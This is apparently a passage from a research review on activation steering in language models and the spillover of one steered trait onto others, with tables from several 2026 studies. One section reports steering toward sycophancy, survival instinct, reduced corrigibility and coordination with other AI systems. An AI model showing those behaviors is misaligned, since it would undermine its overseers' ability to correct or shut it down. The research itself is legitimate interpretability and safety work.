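However, spherical linear interpolation (Slerp), a simpler rotation that turns the activation directly toward the target without using M, did almost as well. Averaged over steering strengths, its success rate differed from COAST's by at most about two percentage points, and its accuracy by about a third of a point. In Qwen2.5-14B, it did slightly better on both. Most of the improvement over plain addition therefore seems to come from rotating the activation without changing its length, and little from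 knowing which directions are harmful to disturb.

The damage score correlated strongly with accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B, below −0.9 on all six benchmarks. But the comparison included many steering strengths. Stronger steering raises almost any measure of disturbance and tends to lower accuracy, so the correlations are weak evidence that M gives the right weight to each direction. The benchmarks also miss many kinds of spillover. For example, a model steered toward warmth could agree with users more often while solving math problems as well as before.

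### Straight lines through curved regions

Braun concluded that steering is unreliable when a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behavior. The days of the week are a clear example of a poor fit. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer, and the seven averages, one for each day, formed a loop.

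If the seven days are evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the center, at a distance of 22% of the radius. No day is there, so activations there rarely or never occur in normal use.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and another through the model's probabilities for each possible answer. To steer from one day to another, they replaced the activation with points along either a straight line or the curve. Probability moved through the days in between in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. In some tasks, near the midpoint of the straight line, words outside the set of possible answers became more likely than any single answer.

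They repeated the experiment with months, letters and ages. Letters and ages form open curves. The table compares the two kinds of path. The correlations measure how well distances between activations match distances between the corresponding outputs along the curve the outputs form. Departure is how far the outputs strayed from that curve during steering.

| Task | Correlation, straight distance | Correlation, distance along curve | Departure, straight path | Departure, curved path |
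|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 0.71 | 0.999 | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 0.36 | 0.999 | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path kept outputs about 2.8 times closer to the model's natural ones.

Another experiment came closer to testing spillover. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long list of words from a random walk across it. The model's activations came to form a surface that matched the grid. Steering along one coordinate of this surface changed the predicted column but hardly affected the row, and steering along the other did the reverse. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that ordinary steering has off-target effects because it assumes a flat geometry, not because intervening on activations inherently causes them.

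This conclusion goes further than the experiments support. The straight and curved paths begin and end at the same activations, so they differ only in between. If the average activation of warm speakers also contains agreeableness, steering all the way to it will produce both warmth and agreeableness on either path.

The grid was also a favorable case because its rows and columns vary independently, while warmth and agreeableness are probably correlated. If their correlation is 0.6 and the relation is linear, speakers who are one standard deviation warmer are on average 0.6 standard deviations more agreeable. A curve through the average activations at each level of warmth would include that increase, so steering along it would preserve the correlation. To make a model warm but blunt, the engineer would need a surface with a separate coordinate for agreeableness, and enough examples of warm,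 blunt speakers to fit it.

Wurgaft and colleagues did not test behaviors such as refusal or sycophancy, and leave open whether these have a comparable geometry. Their method also relied on knowing in advance how a concept's values are ordered. Weekdays have a known order, but there is no agreed order for kinds of flattery.

### One vector for every prompt

The cylindrical hypothesis explains unstable steering differently. It still treats concepts as straight directions, but they can overlap, and each prompt has its own geometry. The central axis of a prompt's cylinder runs from the activation for the ordinary answer to the activation for an answer that expresses the desired concept. A steering vector computed from many examples rarely matches this axis exactly, so part of the vector is perpendicular to it.

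Whether the sideways part helps depends on its direction and on the other concepts involved in that prompt. As steering gets stronger, the desired concept appears early in some directions (the hypothesized "sensitive sectors") and late or not at all in others. The same vector can therefore work on one prompt and fail on another, even if it is equally well aligned with both axes.

The researchers tested this by gradually removing the sideways part of the steering vectors for 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and Llama 2-7B. As they removed more of it, it took stronger steering to make the concept appear, but the models' answers also stayed coherent at higher strengths. Some of what looks like contamination may therefore contribute to the intended effect.

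They also compared prompts with similar axes. These prompts did not need similar amounts of steering with the same vector (the correlation was −0.034), which the researchers take as evidence that the axis doesn't determine the sensitive sectors. Noisy measurements of each prompt's response could also produce a correlation near zero.

The researchers attribute the instability to the geometry of the model rather than to imperfect vectors. But using one fixed vector for every prompt is a choice of method, and a vector adapted to each prompt might avoid some of the instability. The axes in these experiments aren't a practical replacement, because computing an axis requires activations from a version of the prompt that already asks for the concept.

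These experiments measured only the intended concept and the coherence of the answers, so they did not test for spillover. If the mixture of concepts differs between prompts, as hypothesized, steering toward warmth might raise agreeableness on some prompts and lower it on others. The average change in agreeableness could then be close to zero even though most individual answers had changed.

### Comparing methods at equal strength

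Purer descriptions, higher benchmark scores and more natural outputs are improvements, but none of them shows that one behavior changed without the other. A fair comparison would adjust the methods' strengths so that each changes the source behavior by the same amount, then measure the target behavior on the same prompts.

Suppose a plain steering vector raises warmth by 1 point and agreeableness by 0.4, and lowers accuracy on math problems by 5%. A new method that produces the same increases with no loss in math does less general damage, but the two behaviors are as entangled as before. If it instead raises agreeableness by only 0.05 for the same gain in warmth, the spillover was avoidable. That wouldn't prove the old vector was impure, since the new one may be compensating for a link in the later layers, as (1, −0.4) did in the earlier two-number example. To tell these cases apart, researchers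 have to change one suspected cause at a time, such as by removing only the overlap between the two steering vectors.

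## Does removing the overlap between vectors stop the spillover?

If steering toward warmth changes agreeableness only because the two steering vectors overlap, making the vectors orthogonal should end the spillover. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, subtracting the vector for one trait lowers that trait and preserves any other trait whose vector is orthogonal to it. If the spillover comes from learned inference, it should continue, because later layers can still infer agreeableness from warmth.

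### Orthogonal vectors for the Big Five

Bhandari and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B with the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists use most: openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset easily). For each trait, they computed a difference of means between texts labeled high and low on that trait, then combined the results from many layers into one vector.

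They compared the original vectors with five altered sets. Full orthogonalization changed all five vectors together, so that no trait took priority. A greedy version went through the traits in order and removed each vector's overlap with the earlier ones. Two partial versions changed only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and one removed just half of the overlap. Soft whitening was meant to be gentle, but it also made the vectors orthogonal, and its results were close to those of full orthogonalization.

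The steered models answered interview questions based on a personality questionnaire, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on the traits. Each number below is the average rating after steering a trait up minus the average after steering it down, so the largest possible effect is 4.

| Model | Steered trait | Effect on that trait, original vectors | Largest spillover, original vectors | Effect on that trait, orthogonal vectors | Largest spillover, orthogonal vectors |
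|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Llama | Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Llama | Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Llama | Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Llama | Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |
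| Ministral | Openness | 3.3 | 3.3 (agreeableness) | 3.1 | 2.8 (agreeableness) |
| Ministral | Conscientiousness | 2.2 | −2.0 (neuroticism) | 2.4 | 2.0 (agreeableness) |
| Ministral | Extraversion | 3.1 | 3.3 (agreeableness) | 3.3 | 3.0 (agreeableness) |
| Ministral | Agreeableness | 2.7 | −3.3 (neuroticism) | 2.8 | −2.3 (neuroticism) |
| Ministral | Neuroticism | 0.7 | −1.2 (extraversion) | 0.1 | −1.1 (extraversion) |

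Making the vectors orthogonal reduced the largest spillovers by only about 7% on average in Llama. In Ministral it reduced them by 15%, excluding neuroticism, which steering barely changed. Even with orthogonal vectors, steering openness in Llama changed neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness.

The altered vectors also seemed to make the text less fluent. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, the team's earlier study, Llama's answers scored 5.0 out of 5 for fluency when steered toward openness and 3.8 when steered away from it. With fully orthogonal vectors, the scores were about 4.4 and 2.8. With soft whitening, the scores for extraversion were 3.8 and 3.6, down from 4.9 and 4.3. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that orthogonalization removes shared components that the model needs for fluent text. But for openness, fluency fell just as much under the partial methods, which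 changed the vectors less. Since the baseline scores came from the earlier study, some of the loss may reflect other differences between the two studies.

Bhandari and colleagues attribute the remaining spillover to correlations in the training data, and describe steering openness as movement along "a broader social axis". They didn't examine or vary the training data, so their experiment didn't test this hypothesis, though the results fit it. *PERSONA* (2026) similarly suggests that its vectors for "nervous" and "careless" overlap because texts often describe anxious people as inattentive.

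### What orthogonalization leaves in place

Full orthogonalization makes the steering vectors orthogonal to one another, but it doesn't change how the model reads the traits. Suppose the model reads traits A and B along their original vectors, which have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Full orthogonalization turns each vector 15 degrees away from the other. The new vector for A has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original vector for A and 0.26 with the original vector for B, so spillover falls from 50% to 27% of the intended effect.

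Bhandari and colleagues report that their orthogonal vectors in Llama retained between 0.83 and 0.94 of the original signal. If these figures are cosine similarities with the original vectors, each new vector still typically had an overlap of between 0.17 and 0.28 with each of the other four original directions, because the squares of its overlaps with all five add up to 1. That would produce spillover of roughly 18% to 34% of the intended effect. The average spillover in Llama was 69%, so the leftover overlap probably explains only part of it.

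The greedy method gives a cleaner test because it makes the later vector in each pair orthogonal to the original direction of the earlier one. If overlap with the original directions caused all the spillover, at least ten of the twenty off-target effects in each model should have disappeared, but only three were smaller than 0.5 points. Average spillover in Llama was lower than with full orthogonalization, at 1.6 instead of 2.2 points, which suggests that overlap contributed to the spillover. But the greedy method also reversed the effects of Llama's conscientiousness and extraversion vectors, so steering toward either trait lowered that trait.

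These results may understate how much orthogonalization helped, because the steering was strong. Most vectors moved their own trait by about 3 of the 4 possible points, and near the ends of a rating scale, weaker steering can produce almost the same score.

It is also possible to make two vectors orthogonal without changing what either of them does. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random orthogonal directions to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. This hardly changed the effects of steering: the average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Now take two vectors of length 1 with an overlap of 0.5, and a direction u that is orthogonal to both and has no effect on the model. Adding 0.71u to one vector and subtracting it from the other gives

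(v_A + 0.71u) · (v_B − 0.71u) ≈ 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

The new vectors are orthogonal, but the model responds to each as before, so the spillover is unchanged.

### Comparison with human personalities

If the remaining spillover comes from correlations in human writing, it might resemble the correlations among traits in people. *The General Factor of Personality* (van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker, 2010) combined 212 samples totaling 144,117 people and found evidence for a general factor, meaning that people who have one socially desirable trait tend to have the others too. In Big Five terms, the desirable traits are high openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and low neuroticism.

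The next table compares Llama's spillover after full orthogonalization with three sets of human correlations, from *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories*, *Standardization of the NEO-PI-3 in the Greek general population* and *Who excels in online learning in Japan?*. The last two columns give how steering the first trait affects the second, and the reverse.

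| Traits | China | Greece | Japan | Llama, first on second | Llama, second on first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, conscientiousness | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 1.90 | 1.44 |
| Openness, extraversion | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 3.00 | 1.88 |
| Openness, agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 2.70 | 2.89 |
| Openness, neuroticism | −0.13 | −0.11 | 0.00 | −3.00 | −1.38 |
| Conscientiousness, extraversion | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.18 | −1.11 | −0.38 |
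| Conscientiousness, agreeableness | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 2.56 | 2.78 |
| Conscientiousness, neuroticism | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −2.00 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion, agreeableness | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 1.25 | 2.44 |
| Extraversion, neuroticism | −0.49 | −0.55 | −0.20 | −2.50 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness, neuroticism | −0.42 | −0.26 | −0.21 | −3.11 | −3.13 |

Eighteen of the twenty spillovers in Llama and all twenty in Ministral have the direction that the human pattern predicts, although four of Ministral's come from the neuroticism vector that barely worked. The two exceptions in Llama are between conscientiousness and extraversion, which are positively correlated in people.

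The size of Llama's spillover, averaged over the two directions for each pair, correlates at only about 0.3 with the size of the Chinese correlations, and with ten pairs that could easily be chance. The clearest mismatch is for openness and neuroticism, which are nearly unrelated in people. In two of the Dutch samples in *The Amsterdam Open MRI Collection*, they even had small positive correlations of 0.15 and 0.18. Yet steering Llama toward openness lowered neuroticism by 3 points. Similarly, *Beyond metacognition* found that openness loaded at only 0.11 on the general factor, compared with 0.55 to 0.67 in absolute value for the other traits.

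The agreement in signs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a single dimension from good to bad would predict all twenty signs. That dimension could come from the training text, as research on Osgood's evaluation dimension suggests, or from the judge.

### One judge for five traits

An answer's tone could shift the judge's ratings on several traits at once, a halo effect that would look like spillover even if steering had changed the model in only one respect.

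The way Bhandari and colleagues seem to have collected the ratings makes this more likely. Nearly all their published scores are multiples of 1/10 when the steered trait is openness, 1/9 when it is conscientiousness or agreeableness, and 1/8 when it is extraversion or neuroticism. These denominators match the number of questions about each trait in the standard 44-question Big Five Inventory, so each score is probably the average rating of eight to ten answers, all to questions about the steered trait. An answer about having an active imagination contains little evidence of agreeableness, so the judge would have had to rely largely on its tone.

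*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges rate one criterion at a time, following earlier advice on avoiding halo effects. Using several judge models may not be enough, because they can share a bias. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of behavior tended to agree with the rated models' self-reports, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Bhandari and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work.

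A halo effect probably doesn't explain all of the spillover. Steering Llama toward conscientiousness raised agreeableness by 2.6 points but lowered extraversion by 1.1. If the judge had simply scored some answers more favorably overall, both should have risen. Replication Index's *when personality psychologists are high* (2019) describes evidence that a similar bias toward favorable answers on human questionnaires contributes to the correlations among Big Five scores. But van der Linden and colleagues also found that the general factor of personality was related to supervisors' ratings of job performance, so it isn't only a bias in how people describe themselves.

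### Seven behaviors without a judge

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used questions with two possible answers in its main experiments and measured the probability a model gave each, so no judge was needed. The seven behaviors were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate rewards and coordination with other AI systems.

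Raj steered each of seven behaviors and measured the other six, at seven depths in each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 1,176 measurements. The steering vector was always 20% as long as a typical activation at the steered layer, so stronger steering at some layers could not distort the comparison.

Raj then compared cosine similarity with spillover using Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. The correlation averaged 0.290 and ranged from 0.214 to 0.372 across the four models. Shuffling the behavior labels in every possible way produced a result this strong only about once in 5,000 cases. When Raj ignored the signs of both quantities, the correlation was 0.042, which was indistinguishable from chance. Cosine similarity therefore gave some indication of whether a behavior would rise or fall, but almost none of how much it would change.

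Many of the effects were small, so noise may have weakened both correlations. The average size of the spillover was 3.6 percentage points at the most sensitive depth and 0.6 to 1.6 points at the others. Still, the results differ sharply from Kozlowski and Boutyline's word ratings, where spillover was proportional to cosine similarity. Raj measured choices about conduct rather than judgments about a word, and the model may do more computation between the steering vector and such a choice.

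*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) also used two-choice questions. Its method describes each activation in coordinates where every trait has its own axis. The steering vectors stay the same, so raising one coordinate adds that trait's original vector. The method also sets each coordinate to a chosen level instead of pushing it by a fixed amount, so an activation that already has enough of a trait gets little or no push.

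They measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed the steering of another. For pairs of vectors with cosine similarities of 0.62 to 0.87, this sensitivity fell from an average of 1.51 with ordinary steering to 0.83 with the new method. Setting levels without the new coordinates gave 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set second, an average of 0.67. Most of the improvement therefore came from setting levels. The main benefit of the new coordinates was that the order in which the traits were set no longer mattered.

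The results for two nearly orthogonal vectors, one for seeking wealth and one for preferring immediate rewards, support the same conclusion. Their cosine similarity was only 0.03, but ordinary steering toward immediate rewards still affected the wealth score, with a sensitivity of 0.57. The new method lowered that sensitivity to 0.22, although there was almost no overlap to remove.

Ogasawara and colleagues also tried to make Llama 2-7B-Chat less sycophantic but warmer. Steering against sycophancy reduced sycophantic choices from 85% to 46%, but also reduced warm choices from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding a push toward warmth raised warm choices to 30%, and the new method raised them to 43%, still well below the original level. Sycophantic choices were at 51.5% in both cases. The researchers suspect that some examples written to show only one trait showed both, so the vectors may have mixed the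 two traits, which could partly explain the remaining loss of warmth.

### Training each probe on steered activations

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for separate control. It uses the direction of a linear probe as the steering vector for each Big Five trait. To steer several traits at once, it applies each vector at its own layer, so the later vectors act on activations that the earlier ones have already changed.

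Sequential Adaptive Steering trains the first probe on ordinary activations and the second on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations steered by the first probe's vector at random strengths. Because the changes from steering are unrelated to the second trait's labels, the second probe learns to ignore them. In the notation of the first-order account, training pushes r_2 · (J v_1) toward zero. This product includes the effect of the layers between the two vectors, which a direct comparison of v_1 with v_2 omits.

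They tested the method in Llama-3-8B by trying to raise extraversion and neuroticism while lowering agreeableness. The table gives a GPT-4 judge's ratings from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, so a large increase suggests unnatural text.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
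| Probes trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The method moved each trait at least three times as far as separately trained probes did, and the text stayed more natural. The combination of traits was also difficult to produce, because extraverted people tend to be more agreeable and less neurotic. The model can evidently produce combinations that go against the usual correlations.

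But reaching a combination of traits doesn't show that the traits are independent. Steering one trait can cancel the spillover from another without removing the link between them, as in the earlier example with (1, −0.4). Hoppe and colleagues chose the strength for each trait to bring the model as close as possible to the desired profile, which allows such canceling. Their method also leaves the first vector unchanged, so steering the first trait alone must cause the same spillover with or without it.

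The experiment left openness and conscientiousness unsteered. Hoppe and colleagues describe the interference as minimal, but they show the scores for these two traits only in a chart of all five, without figures. Their conference poster makes the stronger claim that the control is "without interference". The published numbers support better joint control of the three steered traits, but they don't measure how much spillover reached the other two.

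### Where the remaining link could be

Overlap between steering vectors isn't the whole cause of spillover, because some spillover remains after the overlap is removed. The greedy results of Bhandari and colleagues support this, subject to the reservations about their judge. Hahm and colleagues removed the target's component from the source vector and still saw the planted behavior in most answers.

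This doesn't show that later layers infer one behavior from the other. The two behaviors could be separate at the layer where the engineer steers but overlap at a later one, where the model has less room for them. In the earlier example of orthogonal directions linked by later layers, the 0.4 in J could represent either inference or overlap. The vector could also be impure, since a vector for warmth can be orthogonal to the steering vector for agreeableness and still contain something that makes the model more agreeable.

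Prompts that describe a character as warm but blunt could help separate these causes, because they should weaken an inference but not a fixed overlap in later layers. Bhandari and colleagues used only neutral prompts, for which both explanations predict spillover.

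## Does spillover match how behaviors vary without steering?

If spillover reflects real correlations between concepts, behaviors that change together under steering should also vary together in ordinary output. For example, a model's warmer answers should also tend to be more agreeable when nobody steers it.

Ong and colleagues measured how 67 behaviors vary with and without steering. The behaviors, such as showing empathy and writing tests for code, come from coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing, safety and general assistance. The researchers scored all 67 in every answer, regardless of which one they were steering.

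### How the cross-effect matrix works

The researchers computed each steering vector as a difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts. They kept a vector as a source only if it reliably moved the behavior it was meant to steer in the right direction. This left 52 sources in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B, but all 67 behaviors could be targets.

A behavior can change only on prompts that give it a chance to appear, so they used 96 prompts of six kinds. Some were vague ("Book me a flight"), while others contained broken code, an angry customer's complaint or a question about hacking. For each prompt, they sampled four answers at each of five steering strengths, staying within the range where the text remained coherent. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated the answers, using a scale from 1 to 4 for nearly all behaviors.

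For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores for target B as the strength α of source A increased:

slope = Σ (α − ᾱ)(score for B) / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

Here ᾱ is the average strength, and the sums run over the 20 answers. The average of the 96 slopes is the entry for A and B in the paper's cross-effect matrix. Multiplying this entry by the width of the strength range gives the total change in B's score. For example, if the strengths run from −2 to 2 and B's score rises by 0.1 per unit of strength, the total change is 0.4 points.

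To decide whether an effect was real, they compared each entry with the variation among its 96 slopes. An ordinary 5% test would pass about 172 of the 3,432 pairs in each Gemma model by chance. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that only about 5% of the effects that pass should be false.

Matrices computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed fairly well, with rank (Spearman) correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. A second judge model from another family agreed with the first at 0.93 on the answers it re-rated. The evidence from human ratings is weaker. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, and only four behaviors met the standard for agreement that the team had set in advance.

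### One pattern under steering

Steering had a significant effect on 33% of the pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed only nine. The largest effect in that model came from steering toward explaining policies clearly, which raised initiative by 1.09 points. General disruption can't explain these effects, since steering along random directions hardly changed scores even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

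A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. Initiative, concrete examples and step-by-step teaching were at one end, and minimal answers and punchy advertising copy were at the other. Vectors usually changed how much the model elaborated, in addition to any other effects they had.

The leading pattern might have arisen because the judge gave longer answers higher scores on many behaviors. To check, Ong and colleagues measured how scores depended on length in unsteered answers and subtracted that effect from every score. The leading pattern then explained 71% to 76% of the variation, compared with 56% to 65% in the same calculation without the correction, so the judge's usual response to length wasn't producing it. However, sources that lengthened answers more did show the pattern more strongly.

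The 64% comes mostly from the largest effects. When the researchers subtracted the pattern, 43% to 50% of the significant spillovers kept more than half their size. In the Gemma models, most of the spillover onto the core safety behaviors was also outside the pattern. A tendency to elaborate therefore explains much of the total change but leaves many links between particular behaviors unexplained.

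### The same behaviors without steering

The researchers also scored the 67 behaviors in 1,288 unsteered answers from each Gemma model and 2,039 from Qwen. The table compares the patterns in these answers with those under steering. The effective number of patterns is 1 divided by the sum of each pattern's squared share of the variation, so it would be 1 if a single pattern explained all of it.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
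|---|---|---|---|
| Share of leading pattern, with steering | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Share of leading pattern, without steering | 10.0% | 9.9% | 8.6% |
| Effective number of patterns, with steering | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Effective number of patterns, without steering | 28.9 | 29.5 | 31.9 |
| Rank correlation between the two leading patterns | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Spillover was therefore much more uniform than ordinary variation, and its leading pattern was different. Ong and colleagues conclude that steering introduces the interactions. If spillover only reflected how the behaviors normally vary together, the two leading patterns should have been much more alike.

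However, the gap between 64% and 10% exaggerates the difference, because the 64% figure gives more weight to behaviors whose scores move a lot, while the 10% figure puts all behaviors on the same scale. The effective numbers under steering also use a common scale. With an effective number of 4.6, the leading share can't exceed 47%, because its square can't exceed 1/4.6.

Averaging also widens the gap. Each entry in the matrix averages the results of 1,920 answers, which removes most of the noise in individual answers, while the unsteered correlations compare single answers. If every behavior took part equally in one pattern, noise would have to make up about 80% of the variation in scores to shrink the pattern's share from 47% to 10%. That is a lot of noise, though not impossible when most prompts give many of the behaviors little chance to appear.

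Particular pairs of behaviors could also match even if the leading patterns differ. The appendices compare pairs directly only once, for 26 sources in Gemma-3-4B. The researchers measured how similar behaviors were from the judge's scores on unsteered answers, then used that similarity to predict spillover for behaviors left out of the fit. It explained none of the variation (R² = −0.014, where 0 means no predictive value). They estimate that the test would usually have detected a measure that explained about 4% of the variation. This is evidence against a close match, but the researchers don't give the formula for the similarity or report the same test for the other two models.

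Another check covered pairs of behaviors that seemed to exclude each other in unsteered answers, meaning that a high score on one came with a low score on the other at least 95% of the time. These pairs made up 12% to 17% of the significant effects, almost exactly their share of all pairs. Their share of the effects should have been much larger if spillover came mainly from such conflicts. But some of these pairs may not conflict at all. Empathy and code comments, for example, may rarely appear together because angry customers don't usually ask for code.

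### Correlation and the effect of an intervention

Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half come from upset customers. Without steering, answers about code score 3 for documentation and 1 for empathy, and answers to customers score the reverse. Across all these answers, the two behaviors are perfectly negatively correlated. Suppose also that steering toward empathy makes the model elaborate more, which raises both scores by half a point on every prompt. The spillover is then positive, even though the correlation without steering is negative.

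The correlation in this example comes from differences between prompts, while a cross-effect slope measures change within each prompt. A fairer comparison would correlate the behaviors across many unsteered answers to the same prompt. Even that might miss a real relation, because a model's answers to one prompt often differ little in how elaborate they are, and correlations look weaker when a variable barely varies. Steering pushes the model well outside its usual range for a prompt, so it could reveal relations that ordinary answers hardly show.

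A correlation has only one sign for each pair of behaviors, so it also can't describe two effects with opposite signs. Among pairs where steering each behavior significantly changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When the researchers randomly split the prompts in half, both halves reproduced both signs for 95% to 100% of the opposite-sign pairs.

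The correlation between thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty is the same in either order, but the two steering effects have opposite signs, so the correlation must have the wrong sign for one of them. The earlier argument from rational inference has the same problem unless it brings in a third concept. In the other 74% to 82% of pairs, the two effects had the same sign. Real relations would produce this, but so would a single pattern of elaboration, in which behaviors at the same end raise each other and behaviors at opposite ends lower each other.

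Cosine similarity is symmetric too. It explained at most 19% of the variation in spillover for left-out behaviors, or 23% in the best of several adjusted versions. This fits Raj's finding that cosine similarity poorly predicts the size of spillover between behaviors, though it closely predicted spillover between the word scales of Kozlowski and Boutyline. Vectors closer to the refusal vector did not raise refusal more, so similarity to that vector also failed as a safety check.

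### Forecasting spillover from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues tested the forecasting rule from the first-order account, r_B · (W v_A), on sources whose spillover they had held out. They fitted the probe r_B and the matrix W to unsteered answers, with W standing in for the layers in between.

The next table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects for each held-out source. It covers only the 37 to 46 targets per model that probes could reliably detect in unsteered answers, except for the comparison of written definitions, which didn't depend on probes.

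| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of written definitions | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Cosine similarity of steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe applied directly to the steering vector | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe applied after W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe applied to the actual change in activations | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Limit from measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

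Forecasts from unsteered answers were far from perfect but clearly better than chance, so spillover partly follows relations between behaviors that were already in the model. The forecasts also did more than identify targets that any vector would move. When the researchers used all 67 targets and subtracted each one's average response, the correlation fell only from 0.22 to 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.27 to 0.26 in Qwen.

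The forecasts used measured spillover from other behaviors to choose one setting for fitting W. With that setting fixed in advance, the correlations were 0.27, 0.33 and 0.35, so most of the forecasts' success did not depend on the measured spillover.

For the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecasts got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity got it right 66% to 75% of the time on its own largest predictions, and the difference between it and the forecasts could be due to chance.

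The size of an effect depended more on the target than on the source. The target alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in size, compared with 5% to 15% for the source alone. Ranking targets by how much they had moved under other vectors identified the largest effects better than the forecasts did.

These results don't show that the structure consists of real relations between concepts. A probe for expertise trained on ordinary answers may rely partly on length, because expert answers tend to be longer. It would then correctly predict how steering for brevity affects expertise, whether the link came from meaning, from a regularity in the training text or from overlap in how the model stores the two behaviors. The poor results for written definitions are weak evidence against shared meaning, since definitions of opposite behaviors can use many of the same words.

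Another result suggests that ordinary relations explain only part of the spillover. The researchers fitted new readout directions to the activation and score changes measured during steering, then tested them on held-out sources. The correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70, compared with only 0.16 to 0.23 when the source labels were shuffled before fitting. The activations therefore contained much more information about spillover than the original probes captured. The original probes may have missed it because steering moves activations to places where the usual relation between activations and behavior no longer holds, or because one or two thousand answers were too few to train good probes.

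### Prompting and training instead of steering

Prompting also produces a contrast between elaborate and terse answers, which suggests that adding a vector isn't what makes spillover so uniform. Cho and colleagues found that style words formed groups according to their effect on length. Like the "expert" prompt, prompts for detailed or outgoing answers usually made them longer than neutral ones, while prompts for concise or efficient answers did so in fewer than 21% of comparisons.

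Steering may still add side effects of its own. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods with prompting in two Gemma models, using eleven measures of side effects. No steering method consistently offered a better trade-off than prompting, and methods that learn the intervention through training generally did better than those that don't.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied 24 traits in three models without using steering vectors. They brought out each trait through written instructions, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 sample answers, or reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. Not every method suited every model. The average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the intended one.

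To test whether spillover followed patterns in human personality, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 convert published findings about people into a prediction for every pair of traits. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the spillover from fine-tuning. The average spillover from fine-tuning for the other traits was a better predictor of a given target's spillover, at 0.58. As with steering, much of the spillover did not depend on which trait they were trying to change.

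In Qwen3.5-9B, this common shift closely matched the differences between the assistant and its base model, the version without assistant training (a correlation of 0.88), so elaboration does not fully explain it. Fine-tuning for almost any trait seems to have undone some of that training. Fine-tuning on examples meant to bring out no particular trait also shifted the traits, but less.

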